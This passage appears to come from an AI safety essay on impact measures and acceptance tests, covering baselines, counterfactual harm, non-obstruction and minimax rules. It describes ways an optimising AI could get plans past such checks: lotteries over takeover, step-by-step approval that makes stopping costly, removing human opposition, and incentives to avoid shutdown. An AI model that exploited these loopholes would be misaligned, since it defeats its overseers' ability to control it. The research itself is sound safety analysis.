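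Taylor then raised the harder case of an AI whose model of the world contains no high-level mental concepts. S could lobotomise everyone, or do something similar that left no visible change in the brain, without setting back any goal expressed in the AI's terms. Armstrong said his design was meant to avoid the problem of finding human concepts in an AI's world model, which researchers call ontology identification. Lobotomised people would put up less opposition, so the AI could detect a large impact without a definition of lobotomy. Taylor agreed that this made sense. She had assumed that the verifier's only power was its veto, and had missed that it expects to act in the world later.

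Armstrong's argument protects people only to the extent that they are obstacles to the verifier. A superhuman verifier might expect so little trouble from them that removing them would hardly affect v. S might also make people miserable without making them any less of an obstacle. Or it might remove them and waste just enough resources to leave the verifier's prospects unchanged. This last possibility is troubling because it doesn't require S to know v. Human opposition and a shortage of resources both hinder almost any takeover.

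### Two vetoes or a resource gatherer

Taylor also suggested a simpler arrangement. An AI that knows u designs S(u) to maximise it. People then pick v at random and give a veto to M(εu + v), M(εu − v), or both. Armstrong wanted the designer AI not to know u, so that the same code for S would work for many tasks. He also thought two vetoes would be much like one veto held by a resource-gathering agent.

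A resource-gathering agent expects to learn tomorrow whether it wants v or −v, and considers the two equally likely. Armstrong compared it to a person who will find out tomorrow whether they love or hate puppies. That person has no reason to help or harm puppies today, but would want money and power either way.

Taylor showed that the two arrangements differ, because two vetoes impose two constraints and the resource gatherer imposes only one. Suppose S raises v by 1. M(εu − v) vetoes S, since it would lose 1 from v and gain at most a little from u. The resource gatherer expects a change of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so it doesn't object.

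The table extends the comparison to other side effects, on the assumption that every agent expects to act in the world later and that the effects are large compared with ε.

| Side effect of S | M(εu + v) | M(εu − v) | Resource gatherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises v directly | allows | vetoes | allows |
| Uses up resources that any goal would need | vetoes | vetoes | vetoes |
| Removes people who would resist a takeover | allows | allows | allows |

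In the last row, none of the three has a reason to object, because removing human opposition helps whoever takes over next. In Armstrong's original design, the designer AI would object because it prefers v to stay low. Taylor's simpler arrangement replaces the designer AI with one that cares only about u, so it loses the protection Armstrong had just defended. Two vetoes block more kinds of side effect than the resource gatherer does, but they don't replace a designer AI that opposes v.

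### The lottery

Taylor's last comment describes a way to leave expected values alone and still wreck the world. In a simple version, human utility runs from −1, the worst possible future, to 1, the best, and doing nothing scores 0. S tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, S hands the world to an AI that maximises human utility, and if it lands tails, to one that minimises it. The expected score is

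½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

The plan's expected score equals that of doing nothing, so it passes a test for little change in expected utility, even though it is certain to transform the world and has a 50% chance of producing the worst possible future. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the expected score rises to 0.02, and the plan passes a test that requires it to beat doing nothing.

The full version covers many goals. The designer AI works out the default expected value of each v, for instance from its beliefs about which agent will eventually control the world. It then sets up a lottery among maximisers of εu + v and εu − v for almost every v it considers possible, and adjusts the odds until each v's expected value returns to its default. If inaction were worth 0.6 to people, an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of the worst would match it. Every maximiser gives some weight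 to u, so the task still gets done. With so many maximisers in the lottery, the winner will probably have a goal far from human values.

Such a lottery is not always possible. Suppose human utility is 1 if an AI that maximises it wins, −0.9 if an AI with any unrelated goal takes over, and 0 under inaction. The AI that maximises human utility would then need about a 47% chance of winning to keep expected human utility at 0, since 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 0.9 is roughly 0. The designer AI can't give many rival goals a chance that high. The lottery is easiest to arrange if human values are missing from the set, or if the designer AI expects some unknown agent to take over the world anyway, because the default is then already poor for nearly every goal.

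One could defend the test on the grounds that, in standard decision theory, utility numbers describe a person's choices between gambles. Someone for whom inaction lies halfway between the best and worst futures is, by definition, indifferent to the coin toss. If people find the toss appalling, inaction should have a higher score. If inaction scored 0.9, the plan would need a 95% chance of the best future to pass. This defence works if the set contains a correctly scaled version of human utility. But it doesn't show that the test limits impact, because a plan that passes may still be certain to change everything.

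### Possible repairs

Armstrong had already suggested that the designer AI might need to use a soft minimum over the possible v's instead of an average. A soft minimum gives extra weight to the lowest scores. One common form is

soft minimum = −(1/k) · log Σ P(v) · exp(−k · score(v))

where P(v) is the probability of each v and a larger k brings the result closer to the worst case. Take the reckless S from before, which scores 0.99 unless v is human values, in which case the veto gives it 0. With k = 20 its soft minimum is about 0.35, and the designer AI prefers the careful S at 0.98. With k = 1 the reckless S still wins, at about 0.988. So the soft minimum can protect an unlikely v, but only if somebody chooses k well, and a very high k lets a single far-fetched v block almost anything useful. It can't protect a v that isn't in the set at all. It also does nothing about the lottery, which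 leaves the expected value of each v unchanged, so that there is no low score to give extra weight to.

Taylor tentatively concluded that the prior should be the distribution over the values of whichever agent ends up in control of the future. People would then have to trust that human values are probable enough to count. The protection would therefore depend on a forecast, and would be weakest if human values looked unlikely to prevail. Taylor also pointed out that Armstrong seemed to be making a stronger claim, that the design would work even without a prior that took human values seriously. In the other discussion of the post, Armstrong argued that it is much easier to define a class of utility functions that probably contains a good one than to pick out the good one. He added that killing many people would disrupt many utility functions in one direction or the other, which might limit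 impact even if nobody could define the right class.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could select a class of functions likely to contain actual and potential human values, or close approximations to them. People would then add a variety of other functions to guard against unforeseen weaknesses. This addresses the problem of missing values, but it requires trusting another superhuman system to choose the set.

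Their formula for R may also handle the lottery, because it compares expected utilities after taking facts into account. If one of the facts is that the coin lands heads, human utility is 1 with the AI and 0 without it, and the penalty is large. But the same feature penalises harmless accidents. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this should count as low impact, since many small things could have swung the result. Yet given enough facts about the voter, the breakfast makes a large and predictable difference.

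Their earlier measure, which compares the probabilities of different kinds of world, separates the two cases better. Before the election, the breakfast barely changes Alice's chances, while the lottery raises the probability of a takeover from its default to certainty. Tracking a list of quantities such as air pressure and share prices could reveal that change even if the AI had no concept of human welfare. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set the listed quantities to any values it chose. The measure therefore has to stop the AI before it begins to make sweeping changes.

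## What counts as doing nothing?

How hard it is for a plan to pass the beat-nothing test depends on the baseline, which is what would happen if the AI did nothing. Almost any plan passes if that would be a disaster, and almost none passes if people would have managed very well without the AI. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous, because an AI can stay idle from the start or stop halfway through, and the rest of the world carries on either way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it, and show that a badly chosen baseline can give an AI a reason to do damage. Their paper is about penalizing change, but most of their examples also matter for a test that accepts or rejects plans.

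### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the world as the AI found it. If s₀ is the state of the world at the start and s′ₜ is the baseline after t steps, then

s′ₜ = s₀

This works when the AI is the only thing that changes anything. If the vase was whole at the start, it should be whole at the end.

Comparing the world with its starting state goes wrong when things other than the AI also change it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot crossing a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. The dish was uneaten at the start, so a robot that loses points for irreversible changes has a reason to take it off the belt before the customer can eat it. They call this interference.

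An acceptance test that compares outcomes with the starting state credits or blames the AI for trends it didn't cause. Suppose a patient's health is 7 out of 10 and will fall to 3 without treatment. A treatment that holds it at 6 fails the test, because 6 is less than 7. Another patient is at 5 and would recover to 8 without treatment. A bad drug that holds this patient's recovery to 6 passes, because 6 is more than 5.

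### Inaction from the start

Both patients come out right if the baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the AI had done nothing since the start:

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾

The number in brackets is the step at which the AI stops acting. The treatment now beats inaction 6 to 3, and the bad drug loses to it 6 to 8. The sushi robot has no reason to interfere either, because the customer also eats the dish in the baseline.

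The new problem is offsetting, in which an AI undoes its own good work to return to the baseline. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and a robot earns 50 points for lifting it to safety. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot is penalized for as long as the rescued vase survives. If the penalty is 1 point per step, a robot that keeps the vase safe for 18 steps ends with 32 points, while one that collects its reward and lets the vase break after 2 steps ends with 48.

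An acceptance test may allow the robot to put the vase back, though the test doesn't reward this. Suppose the judge values the vase at 10 and a swept floor at 1. A plan to save the vase, collect the reward, put the vase back and sweep the floor still beats inaction by 1.

### Inaction from the current step

Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli removed the incentive to offset by moving the baseline forward at every step. They did this as part of attainable utility preservation, a penalty on changes to what an agent could achieve. The AI's latest action is compared with doing nothing at that step:

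s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

Each action counts once, when the AI takes it. After a robot rescues a vase, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back in danger.

The simplest form of this baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and from then on it will break even if the robot does nothing. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the AI predicts what will happen if it does nothing from now on and what would have happened if it had also done nothing at the last step. The vase breaks in the first prediction but not in the second, so the robot is penalized for dropping it.

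Rollouts penalize the AI for setting up a harm but give it no reason to prevent that harm afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an AI driving along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing means running a red light and hitting a pedestrian. The AI receives the penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. After that, the accident is the default, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one.

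An acceptance test that uses this baseline does no better. Suppose hitting the pedestrian is worth −100 and arriving early is worth 1. Once the car is moving, doing nothing hits the pedestrian and scores −100. Speeding through the light also hits the pedestrian but gets the car there early, so it scores −99 and passes the test. Braking would pass too, but an optimiser that ranks plans only by arrival time would propose speeding.

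Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting, which means undoing the effects of earlier actions. Sometimes people want those effects undone. Braking undoes acceleration, and an AI that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself. Undoing an effect is good when the effect was only a means to the task, like the open door, and bad when it was the task's goal, like the rescued vase. A baseline of inaction from the current step removes the incentive for both kinds of undoing.

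She proposes going back to inaction from the start as the baseline and using the task reward to protect what the task is meant to achieve. The designer would reward the robot for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it. If that isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the designer could restart the baseline from the current state each time the AI receives a reward.

Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks in rewarding an AI for the finished state. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI pursue that state regardless of side effects. Second, many tasks have no finished state, and the AI earns reward throughout. Third, an AI that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being shut down. In 2021 they considered the offsetting problem unsolved and called for a new baseline.

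Going back to the starting state as the baseline would avoid the trade-off, but the robot would interfere with the sushi again. A related idea, raised in the comments on Vika's post, is to compare each outcome with the current state. Turner replied that this gives an AI strong reasons to avoid shutdown. The AI is running now and could stay running, so letting people switch it off would count as a large change.

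One reader asked whether the baseline should be given a value, since a default in which a pedestrian dies is plainly bad. Krakovna answered that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the AI did not cause. That answer is reasonable for an impact penalty, but a test that requires a plan to beat doing nothing has to put a value on the baseline. The worse the default is, the more bad plans will pass the test.

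### When inaction is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but not for an AI driving on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction from the start may be no safer than inaction from the current step, because the AI may have taken over from a human driver while the car was moving. An unsafe baseline can also leave smaller harms unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road will crash if the AI stops acting at any moment. If the baseline is inaction from the current step, the AI therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

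Two other baselines avoid the crash: Armstrong and Levinstein's world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on, and what the user would have done without the AI's help. Using invented numbers, the table applies all five baselines to an AI that takes over a moving car, scrapes it along a wall and reaches its destination, for a total value of −5.

| Baseline | What it assumes | Value | Does the plan pass? |
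|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The car stays undamaged on the road | 0 | no |
| Inaction from the start | The AI lets go as soon as it takes over | −100 | yes |
| Inaction from the current step | The AI lets go now | −100 | yes |
| AI never switched on | The trip doesn't happen | −1 | no |
| User unaided | The driver drives there | 8 | no |

A faultless trip worth 6 would pass every version except the last.

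Designers could also write a safe default policy by hand, such as following the road and slowing down. Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes expert knowledge and time and is not always feasible. They consider it an open problem that designers must solve before they can use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

Doing nothing could mean that the AI was never switched on, but Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, people would probably try again. The baseline would then contain the same AI carrying out the same plan a little later, so a harmful plan would only have to beat a delayed copy of itself. They suggest designing the AI to ignore any later attempts to start it.

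Even a harmless AI can make the two worlds differ simply because people know it is running. News that it had done anything might affect AI development, economic policy or philosophy. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore seal the AI in a box, so that nobody outside could see whether it was active.

### Accepting a bad plan one step at a time

A moving baseline can also let through a series of steps that the judge would have rejected as a single plan. Suppose an AI proposes to replace the software that runs a city's water supply. If it never starts, the outcome is worth 0. It predicts that the finished system will be worth 1, so the judge approves the first step, which is to remove the old software. Now the city has no working controls, and if the AI stops, the outcome is worth −10. The AI then proposes to finish the job, which will leave the city at −2. Since −2 is better than −10, the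 judge approves that too. Each step beat doing nothing when the judge considered it, but the city is worse off than if the AI had never started.

This can happen repeatedly. A later step might make stopping score −20 and itself end at −12, which would also pass. It can happen by accident, but an optimiser searching for plans the judge will approve may also find that making itself harmful to stop helps later plans pass.

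The natural remedy is to judge the whole plan against the original baseline before the AI starts:

V(whole plan from s₀) > V(inaction from s₀)

Here V is the judge's estimate of value. The plan really ends at −2, below 0, so the judge rejects it and the old software stays. This works only if the judge can foresee the ending. If the judge thinks the plan will end at 1 with probability p and at −2 otherwise, the plan passes when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 2/3.

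One problem with keeping the original baseline is that early gains can make up for later harm. A plan that does 10 points of good and then 9 points of damage still beats inaction by 1, even if the damage was unnecessary. The robot that saves the vase and then puts it back is an example.

The second problem appears if the AI applies the original comparison again partway through. Suppose the water plan has an 80% chance of ending at 2 and a 20% chance of ending at −3, so its expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. The judge approves it, and the AI removes the old software. If things then go badly, finishing the job is worth −3, which is below the original baseline of 0, so under a second check the AI would stop. But stopping at that point is worth −10. With the second check, the plan's expected value is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, which is worse than never starting.

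This is a form of time inconsistency, in which an agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. Here the AI would give up up to 1 point to get rid of the second check. Moving the baseline forward doesn't solve the problem in general. In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong argued that a penalty measured from the current step is also time-inconsistent, because what the AI does now changes the baseline for what it does next.

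One way to keep a step-by-step check is to assume that the AI will stop straight after each step. Write Nₜ for the value of stopping after t steps, and let the judge approve a step only if

E[Nₜ₊₁] > Nₜ

If the judge's estimates are right, stopping gets better on average with every step, so the expected result can't fall below N₀, the value of never starting. Removing the water software breaks this rule immediately, because it lowers N from 0 to −10. But the rule would also forbid surgery, since a surgeon who stops after the first cut leaves the patient worse off. The designers could treat the whole operation as a single step, but then the judge would again have to trust a forecast of the outcome.

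### What the user would do unaided

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed replacing inaction with the user's own behaviour. Her "Hippocratic principle" states that an AI shouldn't make things worse than letting users handle them on their own, in expectation and according to the user's beliefs. In symbols, for every time T at which someone might measure the result,

E over υ [ ( E[V(T) | user acts] − E[V(T) | AI acts] )⁺ ] ≤ ε

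Each υ is a way the world might be, weighted by how probable the AI considers it. V(T) is how good the situation at time T is from the user's point of view, and ε is a small allowance. The plus sign means a negative difference counts as 0, so only shortfalls matter.

Gains in one possible world therefore can't make up for losses in another. Suppose the AI would do 5 points better than the user in a world with 90% probability and 3 points worse in a world with 10% probability. Its average gain is 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2, so it would easily pass an expected-value test. But its average shortfall is 0.3, so it breaks the Hippocratic principle if ε is 0.1.

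An AI can always meet this condition by leaving every decision to the user. Kosoy sketches a way for it to be more useful. The user regularly reports how likely they would be to succeed or fail by various dates if they carried on alone. The AI chooses a short series of actions from those the user might have taken anyway, favouring ones that lead the user to report better prospects, and then repeats the process.

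An action may improve the user's report without improving their prospects. One reader gave the example of a cannabis brownie, which would make the user more optimistic but less likely to succeed. Suppose there is at most a 1% chance that the user would eat one unprompted. If the AI draws five actions at random from the user's likely behaviour and takes the best-looking one, the chance that it picks the brownie is at most 5%. In general, if the user would corrupt the reports with probability p and the AI picks from the best-looking fraction φ of the user's behaviour, the AI corrupts them with probability at most p/φ. In this example, p is at most 0.01 and φ is 0.2, so the bound is 0.05.

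The series of actions has to be short because people tend to hand over tasks they expect to fail at eventually. They seldom expect to fail within the next hour, so p is small over that period.

With this baseline, an AI that takes over a car has to drive at least as well as its driver would have. Turner noted that the principle resembles his own condition of non-obstruction, except that it relies on the user's beliefs instead of the AI's. But the baseline is easy to beat when the user is about to do something disastrous, such as falling asleep at the wheel. Using it may also make the AI less capable. A reader pointed out that many of the best chess moves are ones people misjudge, and Kosoy accepted that a limited AI might not compete with an unrestricted one.

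The AI also needs a reliable model of the user. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty for straying from a trusted policy doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when that policy is only a learned prediction of how someone trustworthy would behave.

### Harm compared with a default action

Medicine faces a similar choice of baseline, because a drug can look good against a placebo and bad against the standard treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm relative to a default action, which may or may not be inaction. Suppose an agent takes action a and the outcome is y. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action ā, averaged over the outcomes y* that ā might have produced for that person:

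h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. The action's expected gain over the default is then its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

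| Treatment | Survival | Gain over no treatment | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 harms patients who would have recovered untreated but are allergic to the drug, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients. A judge who compares survival rates passes both treatments and can't tell them apart. So a plan can beat doing nothing on average and still kill people who would have lived without it.

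Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximise U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. They tested this on a model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective disorder, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. With λ = 0 the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 it was 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, a small extra improvement came with a lot of extra harm. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect, or halve the harm while losing only 0.2%. These figures come from the model, and nobody tested the lower doses on new patients.

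Avoiding harm in this sense is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the $10, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment. One that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return. It takes the $10 if it is averse enough to harm, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

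Whether an omission counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with, as the omission problem shows. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, which he would have liked. She has harmed him if the default is that she gives them to him, but has only failed to help if the default is that she keeps them. Most people would say she has only failed to help. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* makes the same distinction between a doctor who neglects a patient and a passer-by with no duty of care. If an AI's baseline is always inaction, its failures to act never count as harm, even when acting is its job.

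Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that under this definition the default action can never be harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, even though prescribing that drug is the obvious default. They instead use a default level of utility, so an action can cause harm only if it leaves someone below that level when an alternative would have left them better off.

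Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway. The car's rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will crash in eight. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. His outcome can be scored at 0.5, compared with 0 if the car had done nothing and 1 if he had escaped unhurt, so the car helped him relative to doing nothing. Bob argues that it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved and escaped unhurt. The dispute is about which alternatives belong in the comparison, and Beckers and colleagues don't claim to settle it.

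Richens and colleagues reply that using a default as a point of comparison doesn't imply moral approval of it. They argue that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that the right default depends on the question being asked. This is a fair defence of a definition, but a beat-nothing test also falls back on its default whenever a plan fails, so designers have to choose one that is safe to carry out.

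### If another AI would act instead

The baseline also depends on what others would do. Suppose a rival will cause damage worth −100 if an AI stays idle. A plan that causes damage worth −90 then beats doing nothing. Philosophers call cases like this pre-emption. In an example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so compared with inaction Alice did him no harm, which seems wrong.

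Richens and colleagues deal with this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, because Alice got there first. If Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still done nothing, Bob would have his clubs, so Alice harmed him directly. For the rival AIs, this means comparing the plan with a world where both stay idle. That world is worth 0, so the plan fails.

Holding the rival fixed gives the wrong answer when the plan is meant to stop the rival. Suppose an AI disconnects a hospital's network, doing 5 units of harm, to stop another AI from wrecking it and doing 50. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the plan gains 45 and passes. If the comparison assumes the attacker stays idle, the plan loses 5 and fails. The numbers would be the same for an AI that robs a company of 5 just before a rival could take 50. Richens and colleagues describe a similar pair of cases, one involving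 a thief and the other a mercy killing, which have the same causal structure but which people judge differently. They conclude that no single formula covers both, and that someone has to decide in each case whether effects on other agents should count.

Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use a baseline in which another AI is absent. They imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and two AIs that could aim a laser at it. Deflecting an asteroid has an enormous impact, so a single low-impact AI would refuse to do it. Instead, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give its correct coordinate without expecting much impact. Both are actually on, so together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, since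 each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work. The example also shows that several AIs can have a large effect together even when each passes its own test.

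## Must a plan be better for every goal people might have?

Taylor's minimax rule protects every utility function in a set V, so its effect depends on which functions the designers include. Almost every plan fails if V is too wide, but narrowing it too far may leave out what people really want.

### Opposed goals

If V contains both a function v and its opposite, −v, a plan passes only if it gives v the same expected value as doing nothing would. One such pair may still allow some useful plans, but each further pair rules out more. Almost anything an AI does changes most quantities a little, so with enough pairs it can only shut down.

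V can cause the same paralysis even if no two of its functions are exact opposites. Suppose three shops share 300 customers, and V contains one function for each shop, which measures how many customers the shop gains compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. The three gains add up to 0, so if none can be negative, all must be 0. The AI then can't do anything that would change how many customers any shop has.

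A plan that brought 30 new customers to the area could pass, as long as no shop lost any. The designers could also let the AI act by removing the third shop from V. But then a plan that took 20 customers from that shop and gave 10 to each of the others would pass easily.

### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner's non-obstruction, which he proposed in 2020, protects many goals without requiring one outcome to suit them all. Taylor's rule scores the same future by each function in turn. Turner considers what people would do if they held each goal. Let G be a set of goals, and write pol(P) for the plan people would follow if their goal were P. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to G if, for every P in G,

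V_P( pol(P), AI on ) ≥ V_P( pol(P), AI off )

The left side is how well people could expect to achieve P with the AI running, and the right side is how well they could expect to achieve it if they never switched the AI on. Turner suggested measuring both over a limited period, such as a year, and allowing a tiny shortfall.

A plan can pass this test for two opposed goals because people act differently depending on which goal they hold. Suppose a town has 100 walls. With the AI off, people who wanted blue walls could paint 60 of them, and people who wanted no blue walls would have none. No fixed number of blue walls is at least as good as inaction for both goals. But an AI that gives people money and then shuts down obstructs neither goal, since people who want blue walls can afford to paint 80, and people who don't can leave the walls alone. An AI that paints 70 walls blue and guards them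 helps the first goal but obstructs the second.

In Turner's example game, people can choose between donuts and dogs when the AI is off. When it is on, the AI alone chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. Whatever it picks obstructs some goal people might have. Choosing pancakes obstructs any goal that ranks donuts or dogs higher, and choosing donuts obstructs any goal that ranks dogs higher. The AI follows one policy and can't know which goal people have, so it can avoid obstructing them only by leaving them some control over the result.

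Turner used the idea to explain the appeal of corrigibility, by which he means that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. If people can correct the AI, they can steer it towards whichever goal they turn out to have. Manipulation fails the test, as dictating the outcome does, because it obstructs most of the preferences people might have. For example, someone might ask an AI for help choosing shoes and be manipulated into choosing blue ones, whatever they originally liked.

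An AI can still be corrigible without being non-obstructive, or non-obstructive without being corrigible. An AI that never resists correction is corrigible, but it may obstruct people by acting too fast for anyone to correct it in time. An AI that hides, compensates people for the little energy it uses and later destroys itself obstructs almost nothing, even though it is not corrigible.

The set of goals G can't contain every goal, because any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. Designers might also want to leave out goals such as torture. Whether an AI obstructs people's goals also depends on their abilities. If people were far more intelligent than they are, even an AI with the goal of turning everything into paperclips might not get in their way.

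### Goals that do well by default

Joe Collman objected that non-obstruction protects successes people would regret. If people would serve some goal very well without the AI, the AI must not let that goal be served any less well, even if a small loss there would help many other goals. Collman imagined people accidentally reshaping the world to suit lovers of 1980s hairstyles. An AI that persuaded them to stop and think would obstruct the goal of pleasing those lovers, even though it would help with nearly every other goal.

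A test of this kind allows only Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave no goal worse off. Take eleven goals and two plans, with each number showing the change from inaction:

- (+1, 0, ..., 0) passes, with a total gain of 1.
- (−1, +10, ..., +10) fails, with a total gain of 99.

Collman argued that the AI might even take irreversible steps to secure the hairstyle utopia before people noticed their mistake, because they would give it up once they noticed.

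He also described a case where the test would stop an AI from sharing useful information. Suppose two goals, P and Q, look the same to people for now, so they would follow the same plan for either. That plan is excellent for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. The AI knows another plan that works 99% as well for Q and much better for P. People who don't yet know which goal they have would want to hear about it. But if the AI tells them, they will switch plans and do 1% worse on Q, so the test requires the AI to keep quiet.

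Turner agreed that non-obstruction preserves such successes and that people should aim for something better. He doubted that the default would serve a few goals extremely well and the rest badly. He also pointed out that the comparison measures how well people could achieve each goal if they tried their hardest, so looking at a single default future isn't enough. Collman replied that people who try their hardest can still make terrible mistakes, such as releasing a powerful AI too early. If the comparison leaves out such mistakes, an AI can put people in a position where any mistake is disastrous and still count as non-obstructive.

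Turner replied mainly that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for choosing an AI's plans. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method of getting to the moon. His reply answers the objection to the concept, but it doesn't help designers who want to use the inequality as an acceptance test, because such a test is the kind of rule Collman criticised.

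### How much loss to allow

Turner and Collman agreed that a small margin would fix the likely cases. Turner suggested requiring the AI to leave people able to achieve at least 98% of what they could achieve with it off, for every goal in the set. The AI could then tell people about the better plan for P, since Q would keep 99% of its value. It could also encourage them to think for a long time before committing to anything. Collman thought even a few thousand years of reflection would probably reduce what people could achieve by less than 2%. The plan that changes the values of the eleven goals by (−1, +10, ..., +10) would pass if the first goal was worth at least 50 by default, because 1 is 2% of 50.

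The losses that a margin allows can compound if people apply it repeatedly. If each new AI is allowed to reduce a goal to 98% of its previous level, 35 AIs in a row could reduce it to 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, of its original level. To prevent this, people would have to measure every loss from the original baseline.

A percentage also needs a meaningful zero. If a goal scores −100 by default, 98% of that is −98, so the AI would have to improve the score by 2 points. Under Taylor's rule, inaction scores 0 on every function in V, and 98% of 0 is 0, so a percentage would allow no loss. With her scale, the margin has to be a fixed amount.

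Taylor's variant with a small weight on the task provides one. The AI chooses the plan with the highest value of

ε · E[u | π] + min over v in V of E[v | π]

where u is the task and ε is a small number. She noted that one can limit how far any v falls, and that the limit gets tighter as ε gets smaller. The following derivation, offered as an illustration, gives the exact bound. Inaction scores ε · E[u | ∅] + 0. The AI could have chosen inaction, so the plan π* that it does choose must score at least as much. Rearranging gives

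min over v of E[v | π*] ≥ −ε · ( E[u | π*] − E[u | ∅] ) ≥ −ε · (range of u)

The range of u is the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. With ε = 0.01 and a range of 1, no v can fall more than 0.01 below its value under inaction.

This variant also ends the paralysis from opposed goals. If V contains v and −v, the worst score of a plan that shifts v by δ in either direction is −|δ|. The plan beats inaction if |δ| is smaller than ε times its gain in u. A plan that raises u by 0.5 can therefore shift v by almost 0.005. If V contains the opposite of every function in it, dividing the whole expression by ε shows that the AI maximises

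u − (1/ε) · (largest shift in any v)

with u and the shifts taken as expected values. This is an impact penalty of the form U = u − μR, which Armstrong and Levinstein used, with a weight of 100 when ε is 0.01. So a set of goals wide enough to include every opposite turns the minimax rule into a plain limit on change.

### The scale of each goal

Each function's units don't affect whether a plan passes the strict version of Taylor's rule, but they do matter in the relaxed version, because the AI trades units of v against units of u. Suppose v is the share of 8 billion people who are alive. Because the bound applies to expected values, a fall of 0.01 could mean either that 80 million people die or that there is a 1% chance that everyone dies.

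If the designers multiply v by 1,000, the same bound allows at most 80,000 expected deaths. But they would have to choose a multiplier for every function in V, and one that is too high brings back the paralysis. If V contains copies of v with ever larger multipliers, the AI can't lower v at all.

Trying to avoid the choice by putting every function on the same scale can make matters worse. Suppose each function is stretched so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, then shifted so that inaction scores 0. If v counts how many people ever live from now on, and that number is 10¹⁵ in the best future, 8 billion people account for only 0.000008 on the stretched scale. A plan that led to 8 billion fewer lives would be well within a limit of 0.01.

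### After a shutdown signal

Taylor hoped the relaxed rule might also make an AI respond to a shutdown button. The idea is that people are less likely to press the button if u is the right goal, so a press is evidence that the AI should pursue u less hard. Her formula scores u and each v on the assumption that the goal being scored is correct.

For example, suppose some action raises u by 1 and lowers the only v in the set by 0.005, and ε is again 0.01. People press the button 10% of the time if u is right and 90% of the time if v is right. The AI decides in advance whether it would take the action in each case:

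| Signal | Weighted gain in u | Weighted loss in v | Take the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | 0.01 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | yes |
| Pressed | 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 | no |

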